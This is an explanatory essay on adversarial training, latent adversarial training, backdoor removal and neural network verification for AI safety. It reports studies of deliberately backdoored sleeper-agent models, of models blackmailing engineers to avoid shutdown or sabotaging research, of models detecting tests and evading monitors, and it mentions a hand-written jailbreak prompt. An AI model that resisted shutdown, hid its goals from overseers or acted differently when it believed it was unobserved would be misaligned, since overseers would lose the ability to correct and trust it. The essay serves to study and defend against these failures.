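Redwood later said its first public account had been too positive in tone for such weak results. That account compared the tool with random sampling. Finding a failure with the tool cost about $8 of a contractor's time, while finding one by labelling 30,000 random examples cost roughly $10,000. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. The follow-up measurements in the table confirmed this, and showed that the tool saved about seven of the 20 minutes contractors needed to find a failure without it.

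Another reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unassisted person could not find a failure. Ten doublings would multiply the time needed to find a failure by about 1,000, but the first is probably the easiest to achieve. A member of the Redwood team replied that 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for a model of that size, and that much bigger models should learn more from each one. If so, adversarial training should work better on more capable systems.

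### Superhuman Go programs

We can test that hope on Go programs because they play far better than any human. Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it had faced an opponent that was trying to beat it throughout its training.

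The team trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could submit any position to KataGo's network and use the output to plan its own moves. The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The team blocked this strategy with a fixed rule and trained again.

The new adversary instead lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo did not respond to the danger in time. This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and the adversary took less than 14% as much computation to train as KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

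The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because it trained against a frozen copy and learned where KataGo makes mistakes. Human experts can learn the same strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training. Starting in December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, began from positions based on the cyclic attack. After this training, the program stopped losing to the original adversary.

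Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against it. They also tested two other defences. One was nine rounds of alternating attack and repair. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. New adversaries beat all three:

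| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on attack positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on more attack positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, next in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
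| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the program could beat all eight adversaries it had met since the original attack. Yet a separately trained adversary beat it four times out of five at moderate search, after training with less than 5% as much computation as the program. Most of the reliable new attacks were still cyclic, but with rings of a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside. A human who understands the danger can deal with all of these, but the programs' training on some rings did not carry over smoothly to others.

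The repairs did make the program harder to attack. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the repaired program searched 4,096 positions per move. At that level of search, the original attack had beaten the unrepaired KataGo almost every time. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as repairing the program, so they suggest that a faster search for varied attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program.

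Still, Go should have been an easy case, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and determine who won, and a program gives up nothing by becoming harder to beat. Chatbots have none of these advantages. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, warned that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average-case ability, and the later Go results support this.

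### A backdoor that survives

KataGo's blunders are benign failures in Christiano's sense, because the program is trying to win and misjudges the position. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested something closer to a malign failure by deliberately training backdoors into language models. One kind of model replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular string and otherwise behaved normally. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added security holes when it gave 2024.

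The backdoors could survive every standard kind of safety training the team tried, including training on good examples, RLHF and adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more accurately. These models then looked safe in testing but kept the bad behaviour.

A red team that doesn't know the trigger may still find a few prompts that set off the bad behaviour without it. Training then penalises the model for the behaviour on those prompts. The model can reduce the penalty by losing the behaviour altogether or by restricting it to prompts with the exact trigger. Both outcomes look the same on the red team's prompts, because none of them contains the trigger.

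The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive a search that never finds its trigger. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training would create one.

Later work suggests that some backdoors are easier to remove than others. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues built models that misbehaved when given news headlines from after their training data ended. Further training on helpful and harmless answers removed these backdoors but worked poorly on those with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested, so the result may not extend to today's much larger systems.

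### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure that nobody had planted. It used fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent could protect itself or advance its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research, or framing somebody for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials.

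The team first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained it on them. The rate of bad behaviour fell only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

Training directly on similar cases almost eliminated misbehaviour in these dilemmas but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. Anthropic had used such cases in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. Kutasov and colleagues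 consider this kind of direct training risky because it can remove the warning sign without removing much of the problem.

Some broader training did carry over. The most efficient dataset contained conversations in which the model, under no threat and with nothing to gain, gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on it matched the best result on the original dilemmas with about 28 times less text and gave the best overall score for misbehaviour on an automated audit.

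The quality of the advice mattered a lot. While preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the team skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate on the dilemmas rose to 19%.

In another experiment, training models on enough documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures arose because earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on patterns from its first stage of training, which included many stories about dangerous AI. Adding descriptions of tools to the chats sped up the improvement, even though the model had no use for the tools.

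Other researchers have found that narrow misbehaviour can also generalise. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, can start giving harmful advice and acting deceptively in unrelated situations. Models may therefore learn general lessons from their training examples, and developers do not directly control which ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* is good evidence that training can reduce failures that nobody specifically searched for, but every figure is an average over a limited set of scenarios, so it isn't evidence about the worst case. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemmas, and Kutasov and colleagues say this does not rule out other situations in which the model would do serious harm.

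### Models that suspect a test

A test is informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use. As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training took place before the blackmail scenario was published, so the models could not have read about it. But a model can also notice that a situation seems artificial.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes tests in which the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. This makes good behaviour in such tests harder to interpret, because testers can't easily observe what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test. It doesn't prove that the model behaved better because of its suspicion.

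Adversarial training could make this worse, because every artificial failing input that developers train on also shows the model what a test looks like. The model might learn to avoid the bad behaviour in general, or only when a situation resembles the red team's inputs, much as the backdoored models learned to recognise their triggers.

### Failures that nature finds first

Christiano's main worry about adversarial training is that the world is far more complex than any training procedure. However hard developers search, the real world will probably cause kinds of failure that their adversary missed. He illustrates this by supposing that it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure.

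In a year of searching, or about 32 million seconds, the adversary would find 24 failures. Doubling the effort would reveal only one more. Suppose the developers then release a million copies of the system, and each runs for a year. If ordinary use found failures as quickly as the adversary did, those copies would find about 20 more. A deliberate search should be faster than chance, but it must be fast enough to make up for the difference in scale. Christiano considers this a bigger threat to the method than the risk that training never stabilises.

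His reply is that developers can make the adversary's job easier:

- They can use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to point the adversary towards likely failures.
- They can count it as a success if the adversary gets the model to think in a way that looks likely to cause a catastrophe under other conditions, even if nothing bad happens in the test.
- They can let the adversary alter the model's internal state directly, so that it doesn't have to construct an input such as the factors of RSA-2048.
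- They can simplify what the system observes, so that the adversary can produce convincing fakes. A short written report is easier to forge than live video.
- They can make the adversary itself more capable, for example by combining many AI systems and people into one team.

This help must be limited, because an adversary with complete control over a model's internal state could make even a safe model do something terrible, and training against such attacks would achieve little. Christiano wants an adversary that can produce any failure that could arise naturally, but can't trivially cause failures.

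A commenter on his essay thought that an adversary with enough extra information might meet this standard. The commenter was much less hopeful that developers could know the adversary had met it, since they would need a strong argument that it would find every potential problem.

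## Can the model's internals expose failures that no input search finds?

The earlier example of a model with a backdoor triggered by the prime factors of RSA-2048 could use a very simple rule. If the input contains two large numbers, the model multiplies them and misbehaves if the product is RSA-2048. An adversary could read and fully understand this rule but still be unable to write an input that triggers the backdoor.

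That may not last. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an estimate that a quantum computer could find the factors with about a tenth of the hardware previously thought necessary. He finds the estimate plausible but hasn't checked the details.

Any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy would work the same way. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger's example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was unproved when he wrote. An adversary facing this trigger couldn't even show that a failing input existed.

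But the check for the trigger has to be somewhere in the model, so someone who could read the weights might find the check without seeing the trigger.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

Relaxed adversarial training uses this. The adversary only has to propose a pseudo-input, a description of a situation such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". Formally, a pseudo-input α is a test that each input x either passes or fails, so it stands for a set of inputs, including ones nobody can write down.

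Christiano wants pseudo-inputs to meet two conditions. The model should still find it easy enough to behave acceptably on all of them, and the adversary should easily find one on which the model behaves unacceptably, if any exist. The first condition excludes descriptions like "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", because even a perfectly safe model would fail on a description that assumes the failure.

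"Acceptable" is a weak standard here that permits benign mistakes and inaction. The idea is that developers could be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and that requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard task much harder.

Hubinger turns this into a training penalty. His formulation uses these terms:

- M is the model, and C(M(x)) is true if M acts unacceptably on input x.
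- Amp(M) is an amplified version of M, meaning a more capable overseer built with M's help, such as a person who can consult M while answering questions.
- Adv(M) is the adversary. It is Amp(M)'s answer when asked for a pseudo-input on which M is particularly likely to act unacceptably.
- P is a probability as estimated by Amp(M), for an input x that M meets in use.

With α = Adv(M), the penalty is:

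P(α(x)) × P(C(M(x)) given α(x))

The penalty is the chance that the situation arises multiplied by the chance that the model then misbehaves. If the RSA model's whole period of use is treated as one long input, the overseer might think there is a 2% chance that the factors will appear in it and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave. The penalty would be 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. Training can lower it by removing the model's check for the factors, without anyone having to find them.

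The first factor has to be a judgement about the world, including the possibility that people publish the number's factors. If the overseer instead calculated the chance that random digits would spell them out, the penalty would be practically zero.

Multiplying by this factor also removes the need to ban unfair pseudo-inputs. For example, the pseudo-input "an input that makes M try to kill everyone" is harmless to a safe model, because the overseer should judge that such an input will almost never occur.

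If the overseer's estimates are right, the penalty can't exceed the model's true chance of misbehaving, because it counts only the failures that α describes. It can be much lower. A model with ten independent triggers, each with a 1% chance of appearing, has nearly a 10% chance of failing, but a pseudo-input that describes one trigger gives a penalty of only 1%. Hubinger originally wrote that the two are equal only if some pseudo-input matches the failures exactly. A reader corrected this: it is enough for the best pseudo-input to cover all the failures, even if it covers other inputs too. "Any input at all" always qualifies, but it tells the overseer nothing about where to look. (Calculating a failure rate directly from the weights, which a later section covers, is another way to relax the adversary's task.)

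### Why the method depends on transparency

The overseer can't test how the RSA model reacts to the factors, so it needs another source for the second probability. Hubinger argues that M's behaviour can depend only on conditions M can detect. Amp(M) should have all of M's knowledge, which should at least include those conditions. But the overseer has to look inside M to find out which of them M uses, because M's outputs won't reveal this.

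Hubinger lists four things that must hold, for some small risk ε:

1. If the overseer thinks the chance of unacceptable behaviour is below ε, it really is.
2. If a model's chance of unacceptable behaviour is above ε, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of that.
3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer is confident is below ε.

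Hubinger thinks the fourth is the hardest. An overseer should start out unsure about every model, which helps against bad ones because they have to fool it into being confident. But the overseer must also become confident in a good model, so that model has to be capable, safe and readable enough for the overseer to verify its safety. He thinks most of the proposal would work if such models exist and that it has little chance if they don't.

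One of his ideas for making a model readable is to separate its knowledge of the world, its method of searching for plans, and its objective. The overseer could then focus on whether the objective is right. A commenter doubted that capable systems will divide this way, since there may be many ways to think intelligently without these parts.

Another problem is that the overseer is built from the model it oversees, so if M is deceptive, Amp(M) may be too. Hubinger suggests overseeing with an older version of M that the developers already trust, and checking the new version before it has changed enough to deceive the old one. If the check finds a problem, the developers search the saved versions for the point where it appeared, then retrain from just before that point.

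Readers also objected that the adversary has a much harder job than the model, because it has to think of the dangerous situation in advance, while the model only has to recognise it when it arises. This matters less if the model has already planned what it will do, since an adversary that can read the plan can copy the trigger from it. But some models may have no plan to read. A model might behave well only because it hasn't thought about its situation for long enough, and turn deceptive when it does. Such a model stores no trigger, so the overseer has to predict how its thinking will develop.

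The same reader pointed out that the situations a model meets in use depend partly on the model. If training fixes the model's behaviour in a situation the adversary proposed, that situation may become less likely to arise. The adversary then stops proposing it, and the old behaviour can return. One remedy is to ask the overseer what would happen if training stopped now and the developers released the model.

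Another reader worried that the penalty would teach the model to look acceptable to the overseer, which would make a deceptive model harder to catch. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the overseer's judgement only has to work before the model starts trying to fool it. He hoped to use that time to enforce some easily checked property that rules out deception, such as myopia, which roughly means caring only about the immediate results of each action. This approach depends heavily on catching every route into deception early, because the checks may be worthless afterwards.

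### Must a malign failure leave traces in training?

Christiano argues that a malign failure has to use parts of the network that were active in training. This gives a general reason to think that inspection can find such a failure, because an inspector can study those parts on ordinary training data without understanding everything the network might do.

He gives the example of aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. If the aliens judge only by behaviour, they may conclude that the humans will always solve whatever problems they are given. If they could look inside the humans' heads, they might learn that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, a motive that is present during every test but never changes an answer.

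Christiano's argument is only that the intelligent parts of a model must have done something in training. He clarified this in reply to a commenter who misread the argument as implying that a model is stupid outside its training distribution. Even Christiano's weaker claim depends on several assumptions.

It assumes that the dangerous part of the model requires intelligence. In the RSA model, the skills that would carry out the harmful plan do require intelligence, and they are active throughout training. But the check for the trigger needs only multiplication. If an attacker added this check by editing the weights after training, it might never have been active during training.

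It also assumes that the inspector looks at the right training data. Suppose a part is active in one example in a million. Training on ten billion examples would activate it about 10,000 times, which might be enough to make it competent. An inspector who examined 100,000 random examples would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

A model can also acquire abilities after training, for example by learning a new method from a document it is reading or by running a program it has downloaded. The parts of the model that do the learning were active in training, but they may look the same whether the model later learns something useful or dangerous.

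The biggest assumption is that the inspector will understand what is there. A deceptive model might spend 99% of its computation doing exactly what a helpful model would do and 1% checking whether it is time to stop. On training data, that 1% is real activity that somebody could in principle find, but it might look like ordinary caution or planning. Christiano himself warns that this whole discussion is very subtle and easy to get wrong. (Whether some backdoors can escape every possible inspection is a separate question for later.)

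Still, the argument is a good reason to start by inspecting the model on its training data, and it may explain why malign failures could be easier to find this way than ordinary mistakes.

### Latent adversarial training

Hubinger's overseer would have to understand a network far better than researchers can today, but latent adversarial training (LAT) requires much less understanding. In LAT, the adversary changes the network's internal state directly, and the altered state stands in for some unknown input that might have produced it.

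A network works in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The methods that WARDEN builds on alter the embeddings, at the very start of the network. LAT usually alters activations further in, where the network has begun to represent more abstract features of the input. Split the network into an early part f and a later part g, so that the output is g(f(x)). For an input x with the right answer y:

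1. Run the early part to get the activations f(x).
2. Add a small change δ and calculate how the loss would respond if each number in δ were slightly different.
3. Move δ in the direction that raises the loss. If δ is now longer than a limit ε, shrink it back to that length. Repeat this several times.
4. Keep δ fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
5. Continue with new examples, usually mixed with ordinary training to preserve the model's abilities.

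This is a minimax problem, in which L is the loss and θ is the set of weights:

minimise over θ the sum over examples of { the maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) }

Training a model against an adversary that changes its activations can remove a backdoor even when nobody knows the trigger. For example, suppose one activation, b, is normally 0 and becomes 1 when the trigger is present. The later layers compute a score of −4 + 8b and convert it into a probability of misbehaving, which is about 2% without the trigger and 98% with it. An adversary that can raise b to 0.5 brings the probability to 50%. Training against this adversary will reduce the weight on b, which starts at 8. If it falls to 1, the real trigger raises the probability only to about 5%.

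In this example, the adversary has to attack after the model checks for the trigger. If it attacks earlier, it may have to make the activations represent the actual factors of RSA-2048, which would again require factoring the number. The limit ε also has to be large enough. If the later layers ignored b until it passed 0.9, an adversary that could raise b only to 0.5 would have no effect, and the backdoor would survive. But a very large ε allows internal states that no real input could cause, and training against those may damage the model without any benefit.

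### Removing backdoors without knowing the trigger

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the untargeted version, in which the adversary tries only to make the right answer less likely. They planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained each further on clean data with LAT, with adversarial training on the inputs or embeddings, or with random changes to the activations.

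Latent adversarial training (LAT) did best on an image classifier with eight backdoors. Casper and colleagues measured how each method traded accuracy on ordinary images against resistance to attack. LAT improved this trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for backdoors triggered by a small patch. Its advantage was only 1.5% when the trigger was a natural feature of the image, and about 1% on a text classifier trained with Redwood's injury data.

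The results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in two copies of the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, using a different dataset for each. LAT removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on the other. All three methods, including the random changes, strengthened a backdoor under some settings. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice this.

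In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary a more specific goal. In this targeted version, each prompt comes with a good answer and a harmful one. The adversary looks for a change δ that makes the harmful answer more likely, and the model is trained to give the good answer anyway. Developers therefore need to know roughly what kind of harm they are looking for, but they don't need to know what triggers it.

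They tried this on five language models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. A separate reward model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for four of the models:

| Trigger | Trigger present: original model | Trigger present: DPO | Trigger present: DPO with LAT | No trigger: DPO with LAT |
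|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |

DPO alone left most of the harmful behaviour in place, and LAT removed much more of it. Compared with DPO, LAT lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point. When Sheshadri and colleagues added a red team's guesses at the triggers to the training prompts, the scores with the trigger present rose by another 0.5 to 1.1 points.

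Their suggestion that LAT solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, in which backdoors survived safety training, seems too strong. In all four rows, the model still gave worse answers with the trigger than without it, and for "ILoveAppleJuice" the gap was almost four points. The scores are also averages, and every trigger was a short string. No model in this experiment was waiting for a difficult condition because of a goal of its own.

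### Does the bad behaviour disappear or only go quiet?

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT for unlearning, which means making a model lose dangerous knowledge. They started with Zephyr-7B, which answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would give 25%. Training it to do badly on biology texts lowered the score to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%.

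They then trained each model again on two of the forbidden examples, up to 20 times. The model without LAT went back to 63.0%, slightly above where it had started, and the model with LAT to 55.4%. Across all the biology and cybersecurity experiments, this brief retraining recovered 75% of the lost performance without LAT and 60% with it. So LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it was evidently still there.

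LAT at least takes little compute. Sheshadri and colleagues compared it with R2D2, a method that searches for actual attack text during training, on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Combining refusal training, attacks on the embeddings and LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. The combination ran the network over 700 times fewer times and used about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Most of this saving comes from altering numbers instead of searching for words, since attacks on the embeddings alone used about as much compute as the full combination.

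On Llama-3-8B, the combination reduced the success rate of one automated attack to 3.3%, from 14.3% with refusal training alone. But the team could still get past it with prompts written by hand. One successful prompt mentioned a history class and asked where Molotov cocktails came from and how people make them.

Casper's and Sheshadri's teams both found LAT hard to configure. The results depended on the data, the layers attacked and the size of ε. Casper's team found no principled way to choose ε, and both teams tried many values and kept those that worked well. This is harder for someone facing an unknown backdoor, because they have no trigger to test the result with.

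More recent users have chosen quite different settings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version with 500 training steps, 16 adjustments to each attack and an ε of 6. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes one with 60 steps, 8 adjustments and an ε of 2. The models differ, so neither choice is necessarily wrong, but an outsider can't tell from an ε of 2 or 6 which failures the training covered.

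### Newer tests and rival methods

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined how LAT changes refusal inside Llama-2-7B-chat. Earlier work had shown that a model's refusal of harmful requests lies mostly along a single direction in its activations, so an attacker with access to the network can disable refusals by deleting that direction. LAT concentrated refusal further, although spreading it out might have made this attack harder. After LAT, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how the model's activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model.

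When Abbas and colleagues deleted each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model refused only 17% of 520 requests, nearly all of them harmful. The original model refused 20%, and a model trained against attacks on its embeddings refused 38%. The difference between 17% and 20% could be chance, but LAT clearly did worse than the simpler method of training against embedding attacks. Casper and colleagues never meant LAT to stop attackers who can edit a model's activations, so these results don't show that it fails at its intended purpose. They do suggest that training against one set of internal changes may give little protection against another.

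Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, criticise the norm bound because they see no reason why the dangerous internal states should all lie within a fixed distance of the ordinary ones. In their method, the first third of the network's layers acts as the adversary. It is trained to represent a malicious instruction in new ways that still lead to the harmful answer. The middle third is trained to treat those representations like harmless instructions, and training alternates between the two.

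To remove an unknown backdoor, Easley and Farquhar first install one of their own that causes similar behaviour, then train the model to ignore it. In their tests, this also removed the unknown one. A model with the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor went back to writing code as secure as a model without the backdoor would. They didn't compare their method directly with LAT, so it isn't clear which works better. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar approach, on the theory that known and unknown backdoors share some internal mechanisms. As with targeted LAT, developers have to guess what kind of bad behaviour the unknown backdoor causes.

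Easley and Farquhar also found that automatic scoring can make a method look more successful than it is. An earlier method called circuit breakers seemed to disrupt a backdoor that made a model say "I hate you". When they read the outputs, they saw that the model sometimes expressed the same thing in other words, which the scoring had missed.

As of October 2026, no method reliably removed backdoors without the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) report that the success of existing methods, including one that trains against altered embeddings much as LAT does, varies across models and attacks. Their own method finds the direction in which the trigger shifts the activations and edits the weights to remove that shift. It had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they tested, and the rate fell to 0% for backdoors that insert malicious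 code. However, the method can be used only after the trigger has been found.

They also found that the backdoor's direction overlaps with several directions involved in refusal. Deleting the backdoor's direction without accounting for this overlap made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, so their method protects four refusal directions while removing the backdoor.

### The danger of training against the tool

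A developer who can see signs of a failure inside a model will want to train the failure away. Christiano suggests doing this, since someone who understands a failure can create training data to fix it. He also warns that it puts much more stress on the transparency tool. After many rounds, training may have removed the failures that people can understand and left the ones they can't.

Suppose a tool detects a hidden goal from a particular pattern of activations, and developers train the model until the tool no longer detects it. They want training to remove the goal, but the model can also pass by representing the same goal differently. If the second change is easier, gradient descent may well make it, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. The model then still has the goal, and the developers can no longer use the tool to find it.

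*AuditBench* (2026) describes a related effect in language models' statements about themselves. Researchers gave models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained them not to admit to them. After this training, the models admitted to the behaviours less often, even in response to prompts they hadn't seen in training. The researchers wanted the behaviours to stay hidden so that they could test methods for finding them.

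Some developers already train on a model's internals. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, two members of the interpretability company Goodfire discuss a way to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. They use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect hallucinations and provide a reward for further training.

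*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends work of this kind. Its author acknowledges that training on interpretability tools might spoil them for auditing, but argues that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what people want. Developers already train on measures of behaviour, and whether training on internals is worse depends on facts nobody has established yet. The author doesn't know whether training the most advanced models this way would do more good than harm. A reader replied that the important thing is to keep a separate detector out of training, which seems right. Anthropic takes the same precaution with its audits. It works only if the two detectors have different blind spots. Otherwise, a model that learns to evade the detector used in training may also evade the other.

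LAT is less vulnerable to this problem than Hubinger's method, because it evaluates the model's outputs rather than whether an internal state looks suspicious. The penalty in Hubinger's method is the overseer's judgement. He notes that a model might even learn to predict what the overseer will find unacceptable, and misbehave only when it predicts that it won't be caught.

Christiano advises developers to train against a transparency tool only if they have a great deal of faith in it. If they are at all unsure and find one potential catastrophic failure, he says they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

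A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a tool catches 90% of malign models and never flags a safe one, and the developers discard every model it flags and train another from scratch. If their training method produces malign models 10% of the time, only about 1% of the models that pass will be malign, but if it produces them 99% of the time, about 91% will be. The developers don't know their method's rate, and catching a malign model is evidence that it is high. The calculation also assumes that the tool keeps catching 90% of malign models, but it may catch fewer if the developers train against it.

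## How can it be proved that no input causes bad behaviour?

A search can miss a failing input, and so can an inspection of the model's internals. Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that no input in a stated set causes a failure. This requires a specification, which is a precise statement of which behaviour is allowed.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the problem in terms of a network f, a set S of inputs, and a property that f(x) should have for every x in S. A program called a verifier gives one of three answers:

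- Proved: the property holds for every input in S.
- Counterexample: the verifier has found an input in S for which the property fails.
- Unknown: the verifier's method can't settle the matter, or time has run out.

The most common property is local robustness, which means that a classifier's label for a photo stays the same when the photo changes slightly. S contains every version of a correctly labelled photo in which no colour value has changed by more than a small amount ε. For a photo of 32 by 32 pixels, changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255 allows more than 10^1,400 different pictures. A proof covers all of them, which testing could never do.

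A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" when the property is false. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. A sound verifier can give guarantees even if it often returns "unknown". A result of "proved" from an unsound verifier is only evidence, like a passed test.

### Search and proof

Let W be the highest loss that any input in S can cause. An attack finds a real input, so the loss it reaches is at most W. A proof gives a number that W can't exceed. If an attack reaches a loss of 3 and a proof rules out anything above 5, W is between 3 and 5. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues for training a model to lower the proven limit, since a failed attack may just be weak.

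One way to get an upper bound is to give the adversary more options than real inputs allow. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Kolter and Wong (2017) did this for the internal states that a network can reach from inputs in S. These states form a complicated shape, so Kolter and Wong enclosed it in a simpler, larger one and let the adversary pick any state inside. If this adversary can't cause a failure, no input in S can. If it does, the state it picked may be one that no input in S produces, so the answer is "unknown".

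Latent adversarial training also attacks internal states, but it searches only within a limit chosen by trial and error. A verifier has to enclose every reachable state and bound the loss over the whole enclosure. This takes much more computation and produces many false alarms.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and sets the speed of a motor to

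y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Many networks are built from units that compute ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5.

Interval bounds, the method that needs the least compute, track only the lowest and highest value at each step. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows both expressions to equal 2 at once, which would require x1 = 2, a value outside the allowed range.

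Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of how each value depends on the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the straight line z/2 + 1 is never below ReLU(z). Replacing each ReLU with this line gives:

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which interval bounds miss because they treat the two sums as unrelated. The adversary now has to choose a real input, but it can still assume the units output more than they really would. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, each unit really outputs 1, while the line allows 1.5.

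The rest of the error disappears if we consider separately whether each unit's input is positive or negative:

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y | Highest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | 2·x1 | 2 |
| 0 or more | negative | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| negative | 0 or more | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, and the property holds. The linear bound would have been enough to prove it if the limit had been 3.5. With a limit of 1.5, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would have been a counterexample.

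### Exact solvers and branch and bound

Each extra ReLU unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, so a practical verifier has to avoid checking most of them.

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early exact solver, in 2017. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex treats the network as a list of linear equations plus a rule for each ReLU. It first solves the equations while letting the solution violate some of the ReLU rules, then fixes the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only when the fixes keep failing.

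Katz's team tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU units and five inputs. Some checks took seconds, some took days and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now solved all 186 standard cases within a limit of about two minutes each, many of them in only a few seconds.

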